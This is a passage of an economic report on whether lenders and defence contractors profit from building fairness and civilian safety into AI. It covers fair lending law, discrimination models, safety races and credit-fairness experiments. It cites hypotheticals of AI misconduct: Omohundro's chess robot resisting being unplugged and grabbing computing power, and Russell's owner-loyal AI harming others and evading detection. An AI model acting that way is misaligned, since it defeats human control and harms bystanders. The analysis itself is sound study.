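# Do banks and defence contractors have incentives to build ethical values into the AI they deploy?

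## The question and the terms it needs

Banks use machine learning, software that finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases, to help decide who gets credit and at what price. Armed forces buy it to sort intelligence, find targets and guide weapons. Much of what these systems do affects people who neither bought nor run them, such as a loan applicant or a civilian who lives near a target. This report calls them affected outsiders. It asks whether banks and defence contractors have their own reasons to protect affected outsiders or mainly say that they do. This is as much an economic question as an ethical one, and the answer depends a good deal on who pays when a system does harm.

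A built-in value is a regard for some person or norm that changes what a deployed system does. It can be built in through the system's training, limits on its use, explanations of its output, or a rule requiring a human to make the decision. A paragraph in a code of ethics counts only once it changes a decision.

### One loan and one strike

A woman applies for a $10,000 loan. A model trained on earlier loans estimates her chance of defaulting. The bank turns down every applicant whose estimate is above a cut-off, and hers is just above it.

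A bank can build a value into its model during training, before anyone applies. Let E stand for the model's prediction error and G for the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants. If the bank minimises E alone, it gets the most accurate model it can. If it minimises E + λG instead, it accepts a little more error in return for a smaller gap, and the number λ sets how much accuracy it will give up. At λ = 0 the bank has built in no value, even if it claims otherwise in its annual report.

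American law complicates this approach. Hall, Cox, Dickerson and colleagues (2021), in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, warn that regulators are unlikely to accept methods that use an applicant's race or sex in training, even when the lender's aim is fairer decisions. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders are not allowed to collect data on race. Hall and colleagues think it is safer to build many models without race or sex, varying the other inputs and settings, and then pick an accurate one with a small gap between groups.

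Other opportunities come later. The bank's testers can hold back a model that fails a fairness check. The software can send an applicant with too little credit history to a loan officer instead of scoring her, or the bank can have an officer review every applicant who narrowly misses approval. If the bank turns an applicant down, it must send her an "adverse action notice", a written statement of the principal reasons. The notice must name specific factors that the model used, but, as Hall and colleagues point out, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

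Suppose an army's software compares drone video with phone records and proposes a building as a target, without anyone notifying the people inside. The developer can train the software with a heavier penalty for mistaking a civilian for a fighter than for missing a fighter. The army can require an officer to approve each strike, but this protects people only if the officer has time to review the target and the authority to reject it. An AI supplier can train its model to refuse to draw up target lists, or write a usage restriction, a term that forbids certain uses, into the contract. A buyer may instead insist on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the model for anything the law allows, regardless of the supplier's own policy.

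Autonomous weapons can also be tested before release, if someone is able to run the tests. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, doubted whether defence companies would have the capacity to develop and test safe autonomous weapons, given how far commercial research spending exceeded military spending. She warned that untested systems would put soldiers and civilians at undue risk. Her concern is about ability, which a company can lack even when it has a strong incentive to build in ethical values.

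### Who builds, who buys and who lives with the result

| | Lending | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | The bank's own analysts, or a specialist vendor | Defence contractors, software firms, AI companies |
| Buys | The bank | A defence ministry, such as the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) |
| Operates | The bank's credit staff | The armed service |
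| Oversees | The bank's validation and compliance staff, then regulators and courts | The ministry's own testers and lawyers, then the legislature |
| Lives with the result | Loan applicants | Soldiers who rely on the system, civilians near its targets |

Several companies often build one system. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) writes that three companies built Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Elta built the radar, Rafael built the launcher and the interceptor missiles, and mPrest built the software that controls them. The state also pays for research long before it buys a product, so SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) covers universities and state research budgets as well as industry.

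Two differences between the columns matter for incentives. First, a bank's regulator is a separate body with powers over the bank, whereas a government that buys a weapon also operates it and does most of the oversight. Second, the loan applicant has potential value to the bank. She neither bought nor runs the model, but she would be a customer if the bank approved her loan, and the bank forgoes interest whenever it turns away someone who would have repaid. A civilian in a war zone has no such value to the contractor or, often, to the army.

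### Serving the operator and protecting outsiders

A company might spend money on an outsider's behalf because it is profitable, because the law would otherwise punish it, or because the task itself requires it. A lender that spots reliable borrowers whom its rivals reject earns money on them. A lender that discriminates risks a lawsuit. A missile that hits the wrong house has failed to hit its target. Sellers often present these motives together. Zest AI, which sells credit models, tells lenders that managing unequal outcomes is the right thing to do, that it is compatible with higher profit, and that regulators will want evidence that they have done it.

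Good performance and ethical values sometimes go together. An operator wants a system that reliably does what the operator intends, which is a strong reason to pay for accuracy, testing and control. But this alone gives the operator no reason to protect people it is content to ignore.

According to Omohundro, each Iron Dome interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming rocket may cost a few hundred dollars and will often land in a field. The control software therefore has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of firing. If p is the chance that the rocket will do damage that an interception would prevent, and H is the cost of that damage, firing is worth the cost when p × H exceeds $100,000. If H is $5 million, the expected harm is $50,000 when p is 1%, so the system does not fire, and $500,000 when p is 10%, so it does.

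The ethical choices are all in H. The people under the rocket are the operator's own citizens, so the task already requires counting their lives. But debris from an interception might also fall on a village across the border. If the designers leave that village out of H, the system will perform perfectly by its own measure and still give the villagers no protection, however well it is engineered.

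Banking rules show the same split. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) divides the US rules for managing the reliability, fairness and transparency of lending models into model risk management, fair lending law and adverse action notices. Model risk management is a bank's inventory, independent testing and monitoring of the models it relies on. It mainly benefits the bank, which would lose money on a bad model. Fair lending law and the notices exist for the applicant, so a bank could manage model risk very well without caring about the people it turns away.

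### The vocabulary of fair lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in credit on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. It is always illegal in US lending, and a complainant need not prove prejudice or intent. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. As Hall and colleagues explain, a lender can defend an unequal result by showing that a business necessity, such as cost or profitability, justifies it and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Courts have argued over whether the 1974 act covers disparate impact, and federal agencies have since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement.

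A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. RMA's *How to Identify Less Discriminatory Lending Alternatives and Why the Search Matters*, an article for bank risk managers, describes an alternative that maintains accuracy. Under a strict reading of that description, a lender never has to give up anything, but under a loose one it may have to accept some loss.

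The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in the comparison group (60%) and 225 of 500 in the protected group (45%), the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. If another model predicts defaults about as well but approves 60% of the comparison group and 54% of the protected group, the ratio rises to 0.90, and the bank has found a less discriminatory alternative. No law sets a minimum acceptable ratio. FairPlay, a company that sells fairness software to lenders, reports that many in the industry treat a ratio above 0.90 as satisfactory, 0.80 to 0.90 as a concern and anything lower as a serious disparity.

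The ratio came to lending from employment law. It is a crude measure because it compares approval rates and ignores whether the people rejected would have repaid. Academic researchers more often compare error rates, such as how often a model rejects good borrowers in each group. Hall and colleagues caution that a lender who chooses a model by error rates alone may widen its approval gap. They also present an example in which an automated search finds several models that narrow the gap without losing accuracy. The example shows that such models can exist, but not how often they do, and Hall and colleagues worked for a lender, Discover Financial Services, and for machine learning and fairness-testing firms.

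### What would count as evidence

A stated priority is what an organisation says it values in principles, reports and speeches, and quoting the document is enough to establish it. A revealed priority is what an organisation's choices show it values when acting on its values could mean losing money, speed or contracts. The evidence for it has to be a choice where such a loss was at stake. A lender reveals a priority, whatever its principles say, if it finds the model with a ratio of 0.90 but keeps using the one with 0.75 to avoid a slight loss of accuracy. So does a contractor that delays a sale because its system confused civilians with fighters in testing, or an AI company that gives up a contract over a usage restriction.

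If a regulator ordered a company to switch to a fairer model, the switch shows mostly that the company fears penalties. If the fairer model was also more profitable, the switch shows only that the company likes profit. Even a real sacrifice can have mixed motives, since a reputation for principle helps a company recruit staff and win other customers. But the sacrifice does show that the company gave the value some weight against a competing interest.

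### Two early predictions

Well before banks and armies had today's systems to buy, two computer scientists made opposite guesses about where commercial pressure would lead.

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) argued that military and economic pressures were driving the rapid development of autonomous systems, and that these systems would probably behave in harmful ways unless people designed them very carefully. In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), he attributed the pressure to speed and cost. Milliseconds matter in high-frequency trading, so having a human approve each trade is a handicap. In missile defence, people can die if a decision is slow. He cited a 2010 US Air Force report which predicted that by 2030 humans would be the weakest link in a wide range of systems. A system that needs human attention is also more expensive to replicate than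 one that runs alone. On this account, a requirement for human approval is among the first built-in values that competition will remove.

Omohundro's remedy, set out in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), was to build limited systems with mathematical proofs of safety and use them to construct stronger ones, as masons support an unfinished stone arch with a wooden frame. To show why a harmless-looking goal is not enough, he imagined a capable robot that values only winning at chess. It has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because that would end its games, and to steal computing power, because that would improve its play. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid either act unless the designers add "prosocial terms". He also conceded that a system without safety limits can use its resources more efficiently, so a safe one needs more of them to keep up.

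The chess robot is a thought experiment about machines far more capable than a credit model. A reader can reject it and still accept the point about speed and cost. The evidence for that point is thin, a few examples and some military planning papers, but the point describes an incentive that a bank or a contractor would recognise.

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was more hopeful about markets. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he imagined a domestic robot that has hungry children to feed and an empty fridge, and puts the family cat in the oven. After one or two such incidents people would stop buying robots, so manufacturers have "a huge economic incentive to get it right". He expected a "values industry" to develop, and thought machines could learn much of what people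 care about by watching human behaviour.

The argument is persuasive for the cat, because the family that owns the robot suffers the harm, notices it at once, knows which product caused it and can refuse to buy another. These conditions are weaker for the loan applicant. She cannot see how the model treated other people, so she may never suspect unfairness. She can go to another lender, but the bank that rejected her never learns whether she would have repaid, so the loss never appears on its books. The conditions fail altogether for the civilian near the target, because the customer is a ministry, which may be entirely satisfied. The contractor then faces consequences only through a court, a journalist, an employee who resigns, or a buyer who requires civilian safety in the specification.

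Russell's own examples support this. In a talk reported in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, he described a robot that delays a flight to suit its owner's dinner plans. The owner is satisfied, but the delay inconveniences the other passengers, who don't decide whether to buy the robot. NZ Herald's *How can we ensure that computers do what we want them to* describes both the robot that feeds its owner the cat and another of Russell's scenarios, in which terrorists release drones that do exactly what their operator wants and kill everyone in a police uniform.

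By 2019 Russell had made the problem explicit. The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes a passage in which Russell rejects a "loyal AI" that attends only to its owner's preferences. Russell argued that such a machine would find countless ways to benefit its owner at other people's expense, many of them legal, and that making owners liable would teach it to avoid detection. But he also recognised that nobody would buy a machine that cared equally about everyone, and suggested that society might have to compensate owners for the share of its service that goes to others. That is close to admitting that the market will not protect outsiders on its own.

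Hanson was unconvinced. He replied that if nearly everyone has such machines, they will watch one another and punish cheating, and smart robot servants will cause no more trouble than smart human ones. His answer is somewhat plausible for lending, where applicants can have regulators and lawyers on their side, but much less so for a village that has no machines of its own and no court that will hear its case.

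Russell later put less trust in commercial pressure. In a February 2026 interview, reported in The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he said he believed the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm" but could not do it alone, because their investors would fire them. He was talking about the race to build superintelligent systems rather than household robots, and he looked to governments to stop it.

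## What economic theory predicts

Omohundro and Russell disagreed about what companies would find it profitable to build. Economists have studied similar questions for decades, mostly about hiring, factory work and product safety. They usually start by assuming that a company cares only about profit. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use this assumption as a worst case, because other motives, such as employees' wish to do good, will mostly push a company towards more care. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

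### When a fairer model pays

Suppose a bank could replace its lending model with a fairer one. The switch would cost it $3m a year in profit and bring in $1.5m a year from new borrowers, so the bank would keep the old model. But suppose the old model also carries a 5% chance each year of a $40m penalty for discrimination, and the fairer one removes that risk. Switching avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × $40m = $2m a year. The benefits come to $3.5m against a cost of $3m, so the bank should switch. If the chance of a penalty is only 1%, the expected loss falls to $0.4m and the benefits to $1.9m, so the bank should keep the old model.

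The bank gains by switching to the fairer model when R + qF > C, where R is the revenue from new borrowers, q is the yearly chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and C is the profit the bank gives up by switching. With the figures above, the bank breaks even when q is 3.75%.

The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about punishment famous. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he recalls being late for a student's exam and weighing the chance and size of a parking fine against the price of a car park. He parked on the street, then realised that the city had probably done a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect parked cars. A regulator can save money by inspecting less and fining more, since a 1% chance of a $200m penalty has the same expected cost as a 5% chance of $40m. But Becker noted that people who like risk respond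 more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. A bank executive who expects to have left before any penalty arrives may respond similarly.

Suppose the bank's analysts search further and find a fairer model that costs only $0.5m a year. The $1.5m from new borrowers covers this cost, so the bank should switch whether the chance of a penalty is 5%, 1% or zero. When a bank seems to face a choice between fairness and profit, it may not have searched enough for alternative models.

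Each of these quantities has to be estimated from evidence. Experiments can estimate C. R is harder to estimate because it depends on how rejected applicants would have repaid. Enforcement records give some idea of q and F, though q can change with a new government. The result also depends on how often a search finds a cheap alternative and what the search costs. The sum includes the harm to a rejected applicant only through the interest she might have paid or the penalty her lawyer might win.

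A contractor can make the same calculation, but R is now the extra amount the buyer will pay for a weapon that spares civilians. The expected penalty may be close to zero, particularly where the law shields contractors from lawsuits.

### Prejudice costs money, but group averages can pay

In his first major work, on discrimination, Becker treated prejudice as a preference that people will pay to indulge, and called its strength a discrimination coefficient. Suppose an employer can hire one of two equally productive workers, one at $20 an hour and one from a disliked minority at $16. If his coefficient is $5, he acts as if the second worker cost $21 and hires the first, so his prejudice costs him $4 an hour. In the Acton Institute interview *Economic Imperialism*, Becker explained that the stronger an employer's prejudice, the more profit he gives up.

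According to Open University course material, unprejudiced firms hire the cheaper workers and make more profit. They take on more labour and produce more, which lowers the price of the product until prejudiced firms can no longer survive. The same should happen to a bank that demands higher scores from one group, so under Becker's theory, banks have a purely commercial reason to treat applicants fairly.

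Competition may not remove prejudiced employers as the theory predicts. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, reports the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that, if Becker were right, such employers should have disappeared long ago. One explanation for their survival is that looking for work takes time. In a 1995 model by Black, some employers refuse to hire Black workers, who therefore expect a longer search and accept lower wages. Unprejudiced employers respond by offering them less, so the prejudiced firms need not go out of business. Looking for a loan also takes time, and an applicant who expects several refusals may accept a poor rate even from an unprejudiced lender.

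Becker thought that whether competition removed discrimination depended on how prejudice varied among potential employers and on how firms produced their goods. He also saw little reason for competition to remove prejudice among customers and fellow employees, which he considered more important than prejudice among employers.

A lender without any prejudice can still have a financial reason to treat groups differently. Edmund Phelps showed why in 1972 with a model of hiring, which Onuchic sets out and which carries over easily to credit. The bank wants to know an applicant's true ability to repay but sees only an imperfect score, θ. It also knows the average ability in her group, μ. Its best estimate is

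wθ + (1 − w)μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + σ_ε²).

Here σ² measures how much true ability varies within the group, and σ_ε² measures the noise in the score. The noisier the score, the more the estimate relies on the group average.

Suppose two groups have the same average ability of 600, but people in one group have long credit histories (w = 0.8) and people in the other have short ones (w = 0.5). An applicant from each group scores 700. The bank estimates the first applicant's ability at 680 and the second's at 650. With a cut-off of 660, the bank lends only to the first, although the scores are identical and the groups repay equally well on average.

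These adjustments cancel out across a group, because low scores are pulled up towards the average and high scores are pulled down. If banks lent in proportion to the estimate, neither group would lose overall. But loan decisions are usually yes or no, so fewer people in the group with noisier scores will clear a cut-off above the average, and more will clear one below it.

Competition works against applicants when employers or lenders can profit from using group differences. *Other discrimination models*, a set of lecture notes from Occidental College, explains that prejudiced employers lose money, but employers who use accurate group differences earn more than those who ignore them and can drive those competitors out of business. The notes describe an imaginary, unprejudiced computer program that uses all the available information to predict success, and a credit model is such a program.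 Even without race as an input, it can recover some of the same information from inputs that vary with race, such as an address.

The formula also implies that the bank and the applicant can both gain. If the bank pays for better information, such as rent payment records, about people with short credit histories, the noise falls and the group average counts for less. A profit-seeking bank will do this as long as the value of the extra good loans exceeds the cost of the data.

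Arrow added that a belief about a group can become true because people act on it. Onuchic illustrates this with a model by Coate and Loury (1993), in which workers decide whether to pay for training and employers see only an imperfect sign of who has trained. If employers expect few people in a group to train, they discount signs of skill in that group. Training then pays less, so fewer people train, as the employers expected. Higher expectations would make both employers and workers better off, but nothing in the market raises them. Members of a group who expect banks to refuse them might likewise see little point in building a credit record.

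Missing data can have a similar effect. In a model by Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), a platform learns about sellers only from completed sales. Buyers avoid sellers from a disfavoured group, so the platform collects little data on them. Good ratings for those sellers then become less informative, and buyers keep avoiding them. Banks likewise learn only from the loans they make. A bank could break the cycle by lending to some applicants just below the cut-off, but it would bear any losses itself, while rivals might share the benefit once those borrowers had good records.

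Becker's argument does not apply to a defence contractor, because no rival firm earns money by treating civilians better. Phelps's argument does apply, because targeting software with poor information about a man will rely on the average for men of his age in his district. This may give the army the best estimate available, but a civilian can be killed by mistake because he resembles his neighbours. If the army never investigates whom it killed, the software's developers will not learn about the mistake either.

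### Values that nobody measures

The discussion so far treats the bank as a single decision-maker, but the people it pays to build its models respond to what it rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Because the worker's attention is limited, a bonus for a measured task makes them work harder at it but give less attention to everything else.

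Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right, and that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even when the measured results are accurate and the worker responds strongly to money. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it.

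A bank that pays its analysts for reducing defaults should expect them to neglect fairness, even if its code of ethics requires it. The bank can weaken the bonus or start measuring fairness, for example with the adverse impact ratio. But analysts paid to raise that ratio may neglect gaps in error rates between groups.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when an employer cannot measure how well someone does a task, the employer can forbid activities that compete with it instead of offering rewards. A bank does this when it bars any model from going live until an independent team has examined the model's effect on each group, and an army does it when it requires an officer to approve every strike.

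Ethical performance is probably harder to measure in a defence contractor's AI than in a bank's. A ministry can check a weapon's range, price and delivery date, but it will struggle to know how often the weapon would mistake a farmer for a fighter in a town where no one has yet used it. If the ministry pays a fixed price and rewards early delivery, the contractor has an incentive to save money on what the ministry cannot check. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Laffont and Tirole suggesting that concern for quality helps explain why governments use cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a contractor's costs and add a fee. These contracts remove much of the gain from reducing quality, but they also give the contractor little reason to control costs.

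Askell and colleagues point out that most buyers of a complex AI system cannot judge how safe it is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1m to build and buyers would pay $2m extra for it. A seller that builds it gains $1m after costs, while one that only claims to have built it gains the full $2m if buyers believe the claim. Once buyers suspect that sellers are making false claims, they will pay nothing extra to either seller, and the one that built the safeguard loses the $1m it spent.

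Ethical claims should therefore be common where they are easy to make and hard to check. A seller that has built ethical values into its AI would want outside tests, warranties or audits, because these cost it less than they cost a seller that has not. Defence ministries and large banks can run such tests themselves, so they are better informed than most buyers. But they will test for what they care about, and loan applicants and civilians cannot run tests.

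### Competing on safety

Competition can also increase spending on safety, provided accidents cost the companies money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that rents a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses use it to cut costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes that damage their reputations or bring fines. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the AI company and the businesses can pay for extra safety training.

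Each business tops up the AI company's safety training to a level k_m, given by

k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here b is the cost to the business of a model that lacks safety training, A is how strongly the business's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of training data, and β is how quickly the model learns from that data. When β = 1, the safety level is the square root of bA/λ, so quadrupling b doubles it. A regulator can raise the safety level by increasing b with fines or lowering λ with a subsidy.

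Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each firm spends partly to gain at the others' expense. But more competitors do not always mean more safety, because they also reduce each firm's profit and so what it gains from an improvement.

The AI company may spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's main model, accidents don't harm the company directly, and it gains from safety only because businesses will pay more for a safer product. It negotiates with each business separately and gets only part of the extra value it creates. The businesses would jointly pay for more safety, but separate negotiations give them no way to do so. If Tsoy is right, a bank can be expected to take some care over how it uses an AI model from an outside supplier, but the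 supplier may take less care than its customers would like.

These results do not depend on anyone valuing outsiders, which limits what they can show about built-in values. Harm matters in the model only if it costs a business money. If b is zero, nobody invests in extra safety, however many firms compete. The main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers from accidents, and the analysis excludes catastrophic risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. A slightly higher rejection rate for one group of borrowers meets all three conditions. A civilian death is not spread out or delayed, but it can be very hard to trace to a piece of software.

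Minimum standards raise safety in Tsoy's model, although strict ones can make the product unprofitable and drive the supplier out. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), with one supplier and one business, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the earlier model's lack of competition and bargaining. Neither result comes from data on real companies, and Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

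### Racing to be first

Safety work takes time as well as money, so it can put a company at a disadvantage when the first to finish wins most of the reward. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had in mind a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, but note that the model can apply to other technology races.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, for enmity, is how much a team minds losing to a rival.

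Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

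s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because when skill varies widely between teams, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues expected these results, but the effect of information surprised them. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
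|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In this model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. At low enmity and low μ, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

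More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

A contest for a defence contract should be safer than this race in two respects. The ministry decides who wins, so it can test the bids and reject any below a minimum level of safety. Losing is also less final, since a company can bid again or work as a subcontractor. But in the model, teams don't cut safety to zero only because a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else. A contractor whose weapon kills the wrong people may still get paid. If the ministry judges bids only on speed and price, contractors should skimp on safety even more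 than the model predicts.

Lending is less of a race, because the second bank to adopt a good credit model can still profit from it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules. Their analysis applies only where being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Such an advantage is more plausible for the AI companies that supply banks and armies than for the banks themselves.

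More recent models complicate the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. They keep racing if the risk is low and stop if it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Secrecy helps in the older model because teams cannot react to rivals they cannot see. It seems likely to hurt when firms are trying to hold back together, because neither can be sure the other is doing so. The paper also describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

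Askell and colleagues ask when competitors would agree to be careful. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 4 if both are careful and 2 if both skimp. If only one skimps, it gets 5 and the careful one gets 0. Each company then does better by skimping whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Now suppose customers start to avoid a company that skimps when its rival is careful, reducing its payoff from 5 to 3. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, the expected payoff is 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from skimping, so being careful is better when p is above two-thirds.

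The example includes all five conditions that Askell and colleagues say make cooperation more likely:

- each company trusts the other to cooperate (a high p)
- both gain a lot if they cooperate (the 4)
- a company that cooperates alone loses little (the 0)
- a company that skimps alone gains little (the 5, later 3)
- both do badly if they both skimp (the 2)

Fines, lawsuits and well-informed customers all change these payoffs. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not keep cutting safety to compete. Trust between companies is more fragile than these pressures, because a company that withdraws a safety pledge gives its rivals a reason to expect less of it.

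Voluntary agreements have a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for their owners. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. By this reasoning, a voluntary agreement among defence suppliers would be weak unless the defence ministry helped enforce it.

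### The dominant buyer

A dominant buyer, such as a government buying weapons, is large enough to set the terms of its market. Suppose two contractors bid to supply targeting software. Each can build it for $100m, and testing it thoroughly for civilian errors would add $10m. If the specification does not require these tests, a contractor that includes them will probably lose, because it must bid $110m against its rival's $100m. If the specification does require them, both bid $110m. The buyer can therefore create or remove demand for an ethical value by changing the specification, even if the contractors' own ethics stay the same. An "any lawful use" clause goes further, because it excludes suppliers that insist on their own usage restrictions.

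A defence contractor's conduct depends largely on what the defence ministry that buys from it wants. The ministry will pay for reliable weapons, but it will pay for civilian safety only if commanders, lawyers, voters or allies demand it.

No single customer has this power over a bank. The closest equivalent is the regulator, which can require the same fairness test of every lender, so no bank loses business to a less careful rival under the same rules. If the regulator drops the requirement, each bank goes back to comparing R + qF with C.

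A supplier's freedom to refuse the dominant buyer's terms depends on how much of its revenue comes from other customers. A company that earns 90% of its revenue from one ministry can hardly afford to refuse, whatever its principles, while one that earns 2% from the ministry and the rest from businesses and consumers can, and may even profit if its staff and other customers admire the decision. Usage restrictions are therefore likely to come mainly from AI companies with large civilian markets, and seldom from traditional defence contractors. But a refusal protects civilians only if the ministry cannot easily buy a similar system from someone else.

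## Experiments on the cost of built-in values

To compare R + qF with C, a bank needs to estimate C, the profit it would give up by switching to a fairer model. Researchers estimate C by building credit models from past loan records and making them treat groups of applicants more equally. Military experiments measure how readily people accept a machine's advice, or how often a language model (AI that answers in text) refuses to help a soldier, but readers have to estimate the resulting cost themselves.

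### The price of fairness in credit data

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) tested eight ways of making a credit model fairer on seven sets of loan records, ranging from 1,000 to more than 300,000 applications. It compared each method with models trained without regard for fairness. The protected group was applicants under 25.

To calculate profit from the predictions, they assumed that the bank earns 26.64 cents on every euro lent to someone who repays. They also assumed that a default costs the bank nothing in 55% of cases, part of the loan in 35%, and the whole loan in 10%, for an average loss of 27.5 cents per euro. The profit from one repaid loan therefore roughly covers the average loss from one default on a loan of the same size.

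They measured unfairness by error rates. Let r be the share of reliable borrowers whom the model rejects, and a the share of defaulters whom it approves. The measure averages the two differences between younger and older applicants:

gap = ½ |(r_young − r_old) + (a_old − a_young)|

If a bank rejects 30% of reliable young borrowers and 10% of reliable older ones, and approves 20% of young defaulters and 40% of older ones, the gap is the average of the two differences, ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

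All eight methods reduced profit, by 22% on average. Five of them show the range:

| Method | What it changes | Profit | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Training | −4% | 9% smaller |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | −14% | 3% smaller |
| Reweighing | The training records | −23% | 61% smaller |
| Reject option classification | Finished decisions | −31% | 75% smaller |
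| Equalised odds | Finished decisions | −60% | 11% larger |

The prejudice remover adds a penalty for unfairness while the model trains, like E + λG in the earlier loan example. Reject option classification leaves the model unchanged and changes uncertain decisions in favour of the younger group. It narrowed the gap the most, but a US lender that used it would be deciding loans by a protected trait, which is disparate treatment. The equalised odds method is meant to make error rates equal, but on average it made them less equal, and it cost the most.

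The results look better when the bank can pick the best combination of method and model for each set of records. Kozodoi and colleagues found that it could then bring the gap below 0.2 for less than one cent of profit per euro lent, or 4.91% of profit on average. Closing the gap completely cost more than 35% of profit. They concluded that a bank can reduce discrimination to a reasonable extent and still keep most of its profit.

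That conclusion is somewhat generous. A gap just under 0.2 still allows a bank to reject reliable young borrowers almost three times as often as older ones. The under-25s made up only 2% to 20% of applicants, so a bank could change many of its decisions about them without changing its total profit much. The best combinations were also judged by their results on the test records, whereas a bank has to choose its model before it knows whether new borrowers will repay.

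A bank also needs a reason to accept even a small cost. For a lender that earns $100m a year, 4.91% is $4.9m. This figure already accounts for any revenue from new borrowers, so if the penalty for discrimination is $40m, the lender gains by switching only when the yearly chance of a penalty is above about 12%.

Models with smaller gaps in error rates nearly always had smaller gaps in approval rates too (rank correlation 0.95), which makes the bank's choice easier. The conflict between the two measures that Hall and colleagues warned of was therefore uncommon in these tests, at least for age.

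### Why equally accurate models reject different people

Past loan records are rarely enough to identify the best model. Almost any model will approve the safest applicants and reject the riskiest, but small choices in training can determine whether borderline applicants are approved. Retraining a model on a slightly different sample of the same records, or with different random numbers, can produce one that is just as accurate but rejects different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

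Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 400 in each group would repay. Model 1 relies heavily on the length of an applicant's credit history, while Model 2 gives more weight to rent payments.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable borrowers rejected, group A | 20 | 50 |
| Reliable borrowers rejected, group B | 80 | 50 |
| Defaulters approved, group A | 30 | 30 |
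| Defaulters approved, group B | 30 | 30 |
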